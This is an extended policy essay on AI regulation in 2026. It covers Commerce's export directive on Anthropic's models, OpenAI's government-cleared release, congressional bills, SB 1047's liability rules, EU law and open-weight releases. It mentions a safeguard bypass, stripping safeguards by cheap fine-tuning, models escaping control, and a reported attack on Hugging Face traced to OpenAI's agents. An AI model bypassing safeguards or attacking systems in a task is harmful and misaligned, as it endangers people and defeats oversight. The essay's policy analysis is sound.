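The Diffusion Rule would have given Commerce a control category for model weights, but Commerce had rescinded it. The rule would have fit poorly anyway, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Still, after giving up their rule for powerful models, officials used a general law in a way that few lawyers had expected.

### From a licence to an approval

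On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Four days later, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the earlier letter as "the US government's approval".

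Commerce lifted the licence requirement with conditions. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also stopped more harmless requests. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas important to national security, including time to test their safeguards before broad release. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the letter of 30 June cited a commitment to work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

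This was literally approval, since some of Anthropic's customers could not legally use the models until an official allowed it. But Commerce stepped in three days after the release, so it was more like recalling a drug than approving one before sale. The commitments about future models came closer to advance approval, because Anthropic now had good reason not to release a powerful model if officials objected.

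The release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, came even closer to government approval. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release, and on 26 June the company gave the model only to customers whom the government had cleared. In practice, OpenAI sent officials customers' names and they gave feedback. The company described the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

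CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had the "green light" for a general launch, and OpenAI launched the model two days later. The White House objected to that description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies (*Scoop*, 2026).

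A reader can accept the official's statement and still think that OpenAI needed approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that accepting a delay would cost a developer $50 million and a sudden export order like Anthropic's would cost it $500 million. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than 10 percentage points. Hardly anyone would have put the chance that high before 12 June, but a careful company might have done so afterwards. A legally voluntary request can therefore work like a requirement if officials have another power that the company fears.

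That explanation is unproven in OpenAI's case. The company began showing the administration its new model before Anthropic withdrew Fable, and it may have agreed because it wanted good relations with the government or shared the government's worries about cyberattacks. OpenAI said it took the step because it was the best way to make the model more widely available.

Dean Ball, who had predicted a slippery slope from SB 1047, argued that since Mythos the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", built by repurposing laws written for something else. The critics Roytburg and Nolan cite also worried that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. They had some reason to worry, since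 Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models of comparable ability, and that Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, had celebrated the order. Hegseth's department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Anthropic was still fighting that decision in court.

### The framework, the accord and the auditors

An administration official said the voluntary framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor. The White House then briefed the leading developers. The framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way, but companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having seen it. In September the White House had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether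 it kept the 30-day limit or what happened to a developer that released its model without waiting.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, and oversight of both by an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, but its signers agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

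In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that by early December the Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A promise without a date had become a deadline in about two months. The deadline falls a year before Illinois's audit mandate begins. Illinois can fine a developer for missing an audit, but the federal deadline rests on an accord that nobody can enforce in court.

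This is the clearest federal example of a slippery slope made of small changes. Each step made the arrangement slightly more demanding, and few voters would have noticed the difference between promising an audit and setting a date for one. But these steps concerned audits, which don't give the government power to refuse a release.

### The bills in Congress

By December 2026 lawmakers had three substantial proposals for frontier models. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, report that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. Only one, California Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

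| Proposal | Approval needed before release? | How the government could stop a model | Who would test it | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Yes | Refuse approval | Independent verification organisations | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | No, but models must meet federal safety standards | Commerce Secretary blocks the release or issues an emergency order | Government evaluators inside the company | Stay in force |
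| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | No | New regulator blocks a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Commerce asks a federal judge to halt the model | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Some overridden |

The SAFE AI Act is in some ways stricter than MONITOR, even though it doesn't require approval. The Commerce Department's testers would examine models before companies used them internally and again before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer improves its models or the resources it uses to do so, and could require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The act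 is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

Other proposals would let the government stop a model that is already in use. In the summer, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a power to shut models down. His proposal included company plans for responding to incidents, with responses ranging from slowing a system to stopping it completely. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's models. Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) reports that in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also endorsed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

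Anthropic had called for a legal power to block unsafe releases, and the bill it circulated to lawmakers in the autumn contains one, but sets a high bar for using it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could act only if it could foresee a disaster happening soon that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model.

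In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim wrote that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. He meant this as a criticism, but someone worried about licensing could see it as an advantage. A judge would have to approve any repeat of the June directive, and a report of a safeguard bypass would probably not meet the test without evidence of a coming disaster.

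Some of the wording came from state laws. Anthropic's draft uses the same damage and casualty figures as California's SB 53. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on "independent verification organizations", the term in California's SB 813, though the same advocates may have promoted the idea in both places. Earlier, in June, the law firm DLA Piper found that a discussion draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte appeared to borrow from the state laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). This is cost-lowering, but the borrowed language would support an approval requirement in one bill and make a model harder to block in another.

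### Where approval came from

Anyone who claims that the reporting rules led to government approval of models has to show that officials used something that remained from those rules. The table compares the main steps towards approval.

| Step | Power behind it | What prompted it | What it took from earlier AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | 2018 export law | A reported way past safeguards | Nothing that appears in the letter |
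| Lifting the controls, 26 and 30 June | Same export law | New safeguards and commitments | CAISI's testers |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None, a request | The model's cyber ability | CAISI's testers and the June order's idea of trusted partners |
| MONITOR Act, proposed by December | New law, if passed | Several causes, including the summer's incidents | Practice since June and independent verifiers |

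No row in the table depends on a compute threshold. When Commerce wrote to Anthropic, Biden's reporting requirement had been gone for almost 17 months and the controls on model weights for more than a year. The export law predates both, and Commerce had already sent letters of this kind about chips.

The timing suggests that cyber capability was the main cause. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the June order. That work therefore began around 21 April, in the same month that Mythos launched. The administration had dismissed safety reporting as a burden, but it changed its mind within weeks of seeing what such a model could do. Its attitude changed because of a new model, not an earlier rule. Concern about cyber capability also explains why the NSA's test measures hacking ability, whereas Biden's order counted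 training operations.

The earlier testing agreements made an approval system more practical by providing the government with staff who could examine a model and whose judgment companies took seriously. A government that can't judge a model has no sensible basis for approving it. This part of the record most favours the opponents, especially as CAISI began under Biden and continued after his reporting duty ended. But the testers may also have shortened the ban. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Without such testers, Lutnick would have had only the company's word and Amazon's report to go on, and might have kept the controls longer.

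The agreements did not produce the June directive either. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks before its launch, yet Commerce restricted the model three days after it came out. If voluntary testing had in practice become a requirement for government permission by then, officials would have had a clear chance to object before the launch on 9 June.

The reporting duty may still have raised the chance of government approval, because one case of approval arriving without the rule shows only that the rule wasn't necessary. If Biden's order had stayed in force, Commerce would have received safety results from all the large developers, and it might have started to restrict models earlier, or seen less need to act suddenly. In the comparison at the start of this argument, P(B given not A) turned out to be well above zero. That reduces how much of the risk opponents can attribute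 to the rule, but nobody has observed P(B given A).

Europe offers a weak comparison. The EU had a threshold law and sought access to Mythos, and the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for that access the day before Trump signed the June order. The United States had no threshold law and cut off access to the model. But the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, and Washington had more power over Anthropic because it is an American company.

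### Did the clause against licensing hold?

The government complied with the literal wording of the clause, which says that nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, and the framework stayed voluntary. A later part of the order preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies. Commerce used one of those powers when it imposed a licence requirement ten days later, so the clause didn't apply. The White House official who cited the order in July told Axios that it bars mandatory licensing for AI releases, but the clause only says that one section doesn't authorise such licensing, which is different from forbidding it.

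Anyone who read the clause on 2 June as a promise that no developer would need the government's permission was proved wrong within two weeks. Volokh doubted that promises to stop at the first step would bind later legislators, and this one did not bind even the administration that made it. Opponents of SB 1047 could reasonably cite this against assurances like Wiener's that the bill gave nobody the power to license.

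But Wiener was relying on statutory limits, such as the bill's cost floor, which are harder to get around than a sentence in an executive order. To work in June, a protection would have had to change the export law itself, for example by requiring published reasons, a time limit or a judge's approval before an agency could suspend access to a model. People who fear licensing should look at all the laws an official could use, since they can learn little about the old laws from a narrow new rule.

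### How well each side's account fits

The opponents' strongest case starts with voluntary testing, and each later step used people or procedures from the one before. In 2024 developers let government staff examine models before release. In June 2026 an order turned that practice into a framework with a review period and a role for officials in choosing early customers. Within 24 days OpenAI was giving a new model only to customers the government had cleared, and a source said its general release had a green light. By December a senator had proposed making approval compulsory, and Hashim and colleagues thought his bill would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

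GPT-5.6 is a real case of a slippery slope. OpenAI tied the model's limited release to the June order and said that it was helping to develop a "repeatable process for future model releases". But the slope ran from voluntary cooperation to informal permission, and neither a compute threshold nor a duty to publish safety plans played any part in it. Few opponents in 2024 had objected to voluntary testing. The case also does not fit Ball's picture of an idle office looking for work and serving an entrenched interest, because cabinet officials made these decisions during a scare about cyberattacks. Ball's complaint in 2026 that there were no rules or boundaries is a good one, but rules might have reduced that problem.

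Supporters of regulation point out that the federal threshold rules were already gone when Washington switched off a model. Federal regulation of frontier models was then as light as its critics could have asked for, while California, which had a transparency law with a compute threshold, took no comparable step. Supporters conclude that governments demand approval when a model frightens them, whatever the rules at the time. But if a frightening model is enough, supporters have no reason to think that a mild law would have prevented the demand either.

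I find the supporters' account better on the main question. The approval powers that the administration used in June came from export law, and it used them after a jump in cyber capability. The opponents are right on the smaller point that once government staff test models before release, their opinion can easily become a condition of release. MONITOR's progress in 2027 will be further evidence, since Congress would have to choose between that practice and bills that let the government intervene without requiring approval.

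### The reverse slope on the same facts

Supporters of SB 1047 had predicted that a government without safety rules would respond to a scare by improvising something harsher and less sensible. The June directive looks like a good example. Commerce issued it in an unpublished letter, relying on a doubtful legal theory and disputed evidence. The order cut off every foreigner, including the staff who might have fixed the problem, and Commerce eased it within two weeks. Anthropic said that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this process met none of those standards.

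Officials' ignorance, which the prediction blamed for such a response, doesn't explain this one, because CAISI had been testing models for nearly two years. The officials lacked a suitable legal power and agreed standards for using it. Anthropic pointed out that the industry had no shared scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses, and proposed scoring each one by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, Commerce and Anthropic might have argued over a score instead of whether the model was dangerous at all.

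A federal copy of SB 53 would not have filled that gap. It would have given officials published safety plans and incident reports but no means of stopping a release, so an official determined to stop Fable would still have needed export law. The milder tool that might have replaced the directive is a statutory power to block a model, which is what many opponents feared. The reverse slope therefore gives them much more reason to accept a limited blocking power, with a judge and a written standard, than to accept a transparency rule.

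A second version of the argument concerns bargaining. In late May, after Illinois passed its audit bill, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that opponents of regulation had hurt themselves by blocking federal rules for a year. While Congress did nothing, states passed stronger laws, and with each new law opponents would have to concede more to get a deal. Obernolte was then offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. In Transformer's view, the industry should have taken such a deal earlier, because it "may have been the best deal they were ever going to get".

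Later events went as it predicted. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years and placed binding federal duties on developers earning over $500 million a year. By December, all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place and let the government block models. Someone who had rejected the June draft because it might lead to licensing would now face a bill that requires licensing.

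Still, refusing the June draft explains only part of this. Even if Congress had passed it, the summer's hacking incidents and the Democrats' victory in November would have strengthened the case for stricter rules, and the new majority could have amended the law. No one has shown that a federal law would have prevented stricter rules. The approval requirement has also only been proposed in bills. It would have to pass both chambers and get past a president who has said he doesn't want mandatory licensing, even though his Commerce Secretary used the word "approve".

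## Do liability rules end the release of open models?

A Commerce Department order could get Fable 5 switched off in June 2026 because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have stopped only Anthropic's copy. A law that holds developers liable for harm faces the same problem, and critics of SB 1047 drew two conclusions from it.

The claim that liability rules end the release of open models takes two forms. The first is the prediction about direct effects described earlier, that a liability or shutdown duty makes it unsafe to publish weights from the day the law applies. The second is a slippery-slope argument that a liability rule allows open release at first but will fail, because the people who misuse modified copies are anonymous and their victims can't sue them. Lawmakers will then restrict release itself, because the developer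 is the only party they can find. Much of the first claim can be settled by reading the law, while the second depends on what governments have done since.

### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 went through four definitions of a "full shutdown" in seven months. The first definition, in the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered the model and all its copies and derivatives on any computer in the possession "of a person". The Foundation for American Innovation took this to include copies that other people had downloaded. The shutdown duty lapsed once the developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. But the developer had to allow for what outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning, so it could not rely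 on the safeguards it had trained into the model.

The next two versions appear in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The last is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed.

| Text of the bill | What the developer had to be able to stop | Could it publish the weights? |
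|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The model, all copies and all derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Not if "a person" meant anyone |
| Before the June committee | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except those given out under a standard licence | Apparently, though the California Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret |
| After the committee's amendments | Its training run, the covered model, and derivatives it controlled | Disputed, because the words about control applied only to derivatives |
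| As passed, August 2024 | Its training run, and the models and derivatives it controlled | Yes |

The shutdown objection was therefore a fair reading of the first text but not of the final one. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist quoted by Kohler, feared that people would not build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. Under the final text, a shutdown could affect only people who used the model on the developer's own servers, and they already depended on the developer to keep it running.

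### Modified copies and the $10 million line

The harder question was who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. The February text treated every modified copy as a derivative and placed the duties on the original developer, however much the modifier had spent. The next versions made the modifier responsible if fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original compute, a threshold later changed to 3 × 10^25 operations. In August the bill's author added a cost threshold of $10 million, which no agency could lower, according to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

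Calvin presented the new $10 million line as protection for open source, and it did protect people who build on open models. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting a covered model was not a "developer" and had no duties. But Zvi and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog both understood that responsibility for cheaper modifications stayed with the original developer, so the company that published the weights had to answer for nearly everything small users did with them. In practice the line was higher at first, because the modifier also had to pass the compute test.

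Committee staff doubted in June that an original developer could carry this burden. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI had also told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The bill shifted responsibility at 30 per cent of the original training amount, which for 13 trillion tokens is 3.9 trillion, about 20 million times as many as it takes to start changing the model. The developer had to keep its model reasonably safe under any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

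The final wording also appears to contain a drafting error. Its definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies that used less than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A court could still have held the developer responsible, because the bill also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled" and counted a copy combined with other software as a derivative.

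### The standard of care and the right to sue

The February version of the bill required a developer that could not certify its model as safe to adopt reasonable safeguards to "prevent an individual" from using the model, or any derivative, to cause a critical harm. No safeguard can reliably prevent this once the weights are published. By June, the developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk. The final bill required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, under which a developer that acted sensibly isn't liable merely because something went wrong.

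Courts would have judged a developer's care partly by comparing its safety plan with those of companies that had comparably powerful models. This could have hurt open developers. If most rivals kept their models closed, their plans would include monitoring users and cutting off suspicious ones, which an open developer could not do. It would have had to argue that its model was safe enough without these measures. Open-source licences usually say that users take the software as is, at their own risk, but the final bill voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to users in return for access, so a licence would not have helped.

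The attorney general's power to sue narrowed as well. Under the February text, he had to sue anyone he had reasonable cause to believe was breaking the law, and could seek fines even if no one had been harmed. If a court fined several defendants, it could collect the whole sum from any one of them, which matters when one is a company and another is a hacker with no money. In the final version, he could choose whether to sue, and fines required actual harm or an imminent threat. An essay in Tech Policy Press complained that the state could now sue only after a model had caused harm, but the final text also covered imminent threats. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and left their existing rights unchanged.

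### A stranger's copy, followed through the bill

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model just above 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, and has the model attack a regional power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The police never identify the attacker.

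The stranger is far below the fine-tuning threshold, so the company is the only developer under the final bill. The cyberattack on critical infrastructure causes more than $500 million in damage, which counts as a critical harm if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The state must then show that the model materially enabled the harm. According to Calvin's overview, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

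The next question is whether the company took enough care. If its tests had found that the model could attack power grids after cheap fine-tuning, and it had published the weights anyway, it would probably lose. If it had tested as thoroughly as its rivals and found little danger, it would have a good defence. A losing company could owe a fine of up to 10 per cent of its computing cost, or $20 million, and damages that might approach $600 million. Under the February text, the same company would have had a much weaker defence, because it would have had to rule out the capability, not just take sensible precautions. Nobody could have shut down the stranger's copy under either version.

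A company would weigh this risk before publishing a model. If it puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a court would then find it careless at one half, the expected cost is 0.001 × 0.5 × $620 million, or $310,000. That would hardly stop a company that had spent $200 million on training. If its tests suggest a 1 in 20 chance of an attack, the expected cost is $15.5 million, which might stop it. The final bill would have discouraged open release in proportion to how dangerous the model was, as intended. Expected cost understates the effect on a small developer, though, because one judgment of $620 million would bankrupt it, and it might find no insurer willing to cover the risk.

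The bill would have covered no open model available on its first day, so it could not have ended open release immediately. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed only two models above the threshold, and both were closed. Any effect would have come later, as open models crossed the threshold, and because of the veto nobody observed it.

### European law

Europe has both kinds of rule in force. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open models from some paperwork if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open if it allows only research or makes companies with very many users ask for separate permission. Some models that people commonly call open therefore get no exemption.

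The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can order a recall, but the provider of an open model can take down only its own download page, not the copies people already have. This power resembles the one that caused alarm in California, except that the Commission may order a recall after finding a problem, whereas SB 1047's first draft required a working shutdown switch before training began.

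The AI Act imposes fines but doesn't compensate victims. Compensation falls under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless, which makes the directive stricter on that point than SB 1047's final text. It covers fewer victims, since only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. In the power-grid example, the electricity company could not claim, but a patient injured when the hospital lost power could try.

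The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects a university or volunteer that uploads a model, but not a company that charges for its software or takes users' personal data in exchange for it. Many important open models fall between these cases, because their developers give away the weights and earn money by hosting the models or selling related services. Courts have not yet had time to decide how the exclusion applies to them.

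If a company builds a free component into a product it sells, the company, rather than the volunteers who wrote the component, is liable for its defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies the new version becomes its manufacturer, with no minimum spend like California's $10 million. But the directive doesn't reduce the original maker's liability just because a third party also contributed to the damage. A developer whose model was defective when released could therefore owe the injured patient full compensation, and the dispute would be over whether a model is defective if a stranger can remove its safeguards for $50,000. The developer might also argue that weights alone aren't a product, because the directive's preamble excludes "mere source code".

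The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sued over careless use of AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the carelessness caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. European legislators did extend no-fault liability to software, except for non-commercial open source, but this has not so far led to a stricter liability law, contrary to the slippery-slope prediction.

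### Open releases since 2024

Developers have kept releasing open models since Europe's duties began on 2 August 2025, though releases should have slowed if fear of liability were leading developers to close their models. OpenAI released two open-weight models three days after that date. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which impressed American officials enough to revive talk of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese developers as still closing the gap with American companies and charging much less.

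Open models still trail the best closed model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi reported that its newest open model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. Artificial Analysis gave the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 the same month. One month's scores can't show whether the gap would be smaller without European law, but open models were still competing near the frontier after the law had applied for more than a year.

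All three open models come from China, but commercial motives explain this better than regulation does. An opponent could say that regulation has driven open release out of the West, but California never enacted a liability rule of this kind. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies, as fast followers, gave up revenue to win trust and worldwide use. Leading American companies have more to lose by giving away their best models. Google and OpenAI signed a public letter in favour of open weights in July 2026 while selling mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Liability is unlikely to be their main reason for staying closed, because they did so in a country without such a law.

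### How California treated projects that could not comply

Under the slope argument, lawmakers who find a rule unworkable for open projects will restrict the projects. The response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 (AB 1043) was the opposite. The act requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that Apple or Microsoft could do this, but that volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed code responsible for complying.

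After open-source groups objected, legislators rewrote the rule through a second bill, AB 1856. The rule no longer covers mere components, or anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado made a similar change. In 2024, objections from open-source developers had likewise led legislators to add the control wording and the $10 million threshold to SB 1047.

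These cases are only weak evidence against the slippery-slope argument, because the stakes were low. Little happens if a Linux user's computer doesn't report an age, so a legislature can accept the exception. It might be less willing to exempt a model that helps people attack power grids. Slater also warned that open projects won these changes because people with legal and technical expertise took part, and that many projects lack such help.

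### Who has restricted open weights, and why

In 2026, governments considered restricting open models for reasons unrelated to liability. After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Officials had looked at several options short of a ban, including government purchasing rules and security warnings. Commerce had also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect stop Americans from using their technology without a licence. By mid-October officials had listed none of them, and Washington was relying on procurement bans and measures against distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The export rule that followed in November covers chips and rented computing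 but not model weights (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*).

China came closer to a restriction on 16 October 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list. Twenty-three relate to AI, including large models that meet any of several technical tests. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these tests as 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The ministry said that foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would therefore apply to transferring the technology itself, such as by publishing model weights.

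The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but one part took effect at once. Exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. The requirement covers licensing technology abroad, among other cases, and a licence that lets anyone in the world download a model could count. ChinaTalk notes that the meaning of "export" is less clear for an AI model than for a metal ingot.

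| Measure | What it would restrict | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban or Entity List action on Chinese laboratories | American use of their models | Cybersecurity and competition with China | Not adopted by mid-October 2026 |
| US procurement bans | Government use of Chinese models | Security | In use by October 2026 |
| US rule on remote computing | Chinese access to advanced chips | National security | Issued November 2026 |
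| China's export controls | Transfer abroad of the most capable Chinese models | Control of strategic technology | Draft, with registration already required |

China's draft resembles the first feared outcome, that a compute threshold will grow into licensing, more than the second. It requires government permission for a transfer and uses the same 10^26 figure as the American laws. But the draft did not grow out of a liability rule, and ChinaTalk explains the list as a way to gain leverage over other countries. Trade policy threatens open models at least as much as courts do.

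### When nobody can catch the misuser

The enforcement-need version of the claim is still the strongest, because both sides accept its main premise. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations opposed restrictions on open models in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison reported in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. He took it as an attempt to head off limits imposed in the name of safety, and thought the attempt reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. Anthropic had not signed when Axios reported on the letter in late July.

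The signatories drew the opposite conclusion from the premise. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that protections should address "real and demonstrated harms". Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, took a similar view in September, in an interview reported by the conservative site Townhall (2026). He thought existing laws on cyberattacks were probably enough if governments enforced them. His company had just suffered an attack, which gives his view some weight, but investigators had traced that attack to OpenAI's agents. Existing law works best when someone can identify the culprit, and the slope argument concerns cases where nobody can.

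In Volokh's marijuana example, the lenient ban itself created the widespread lawbreaking that voters then wanted to stop. With open models, by contrast, strangers will misuse modified copies whether or not the developer is liable, so most of the pressure for a ban would exist without a liability rule. The rule can add to that pressure in one way. A court might clear the developer in the power-grid case because it took reasonable care, and the stranger might never be found. The victims would then get nothing, and legislators might respond by making developers pay regardless of care. If the law also had no exception for open source, many companies would stop publishing their models. This is a plausible slope from a mild liability rule to a harsh one, though no such case had reached a court.

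A liability rule can also reduce the pressure to ban open models. A developer that might have to pay damages has a reason to test how easily others can remove a model's safeguards, and to withhold the model if they are too easy to remove, which makes a disaster less likely. Victims who receive damages have less need for a ban. Without a liability rule, a legislature frightened by an open model would have few options between doing nothing and forbidding release.

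The best argument for expecting restrictions on open models is based on the power to stop a model rather than on liability. A government that can order a company to switch off a closed model can't stop an open one that way after release, so it has to act beforehand. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported SB 1047, stressed that harm from open models can be irreversible. Anyone who agrees with him and wants the government to be able to block models has reason to prefer approval before release, at least for open weights. Of the three main bills before Congress in December 2026, only the MONITOR Act requires such approval, but serious misuse could lead to the same requirement in the others.

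A ban is also less likely because it would be hard to enforce, as Howard's argument about home computers suggested in 2023. If Congress stopped American companies from publishing weights, people could download Chinese ones unless the government policed downloads, which is why Uko's report describes a ban on Chinese models as nearly impossible to enforce. Officials who faced this problem in 2026 chose controls they could apply, such as rules on what agencies buy. A ban would also have to overcome opposition from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and more than 200 other organisations, which is much stronger than the opposition to AB 1043.

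No open model has yet caused harm on the scale that SB 1047 described, so the mechanism is largely untested. The clearest test would come if an open model reached the hacking ability that alarmed officials in Mythos, and someone used a modified copy for a serious attack. If governments then restricted open release, researchers could compare places that had a liability rule with places that didn't. From December 2026, Europe is the obvious example of a place with such a rule, and most American states are examples of places without one.

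## The same tests applied to the gradual deployment of AI

Some people who want AI safety rules make a slippery-slope argument about AI companies. In their view, a company would come to release a dangerous system gradually, without anyone ever deciding to. It releases a model a little more capable than its last one, and nothing terrible happens. By then it has customers who rely on the model, data-centre contracts to pay for and rivals preparing competing models, all of which make the next release easier to approve. After enough rounds, it releases a system that its own staff would have rejected at the start.

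This argument about deployment has the same form as Ball's forecast about the Frontier Model Division. The first release may be harmless, but the fear is that a later one won't be. Releasing ever more capable models isn't a slippery slope if the company's safeguards improve as fast as its models do. The claim is meaningful only if the company lowers its standard for what is safe enough to release or its safeguards become weaker relative to what its models can do. Harm that people do with today's model is a direct effect of today's release, which is a separate matter from whether the next release will be more reckless.

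### From fifty partners to the public

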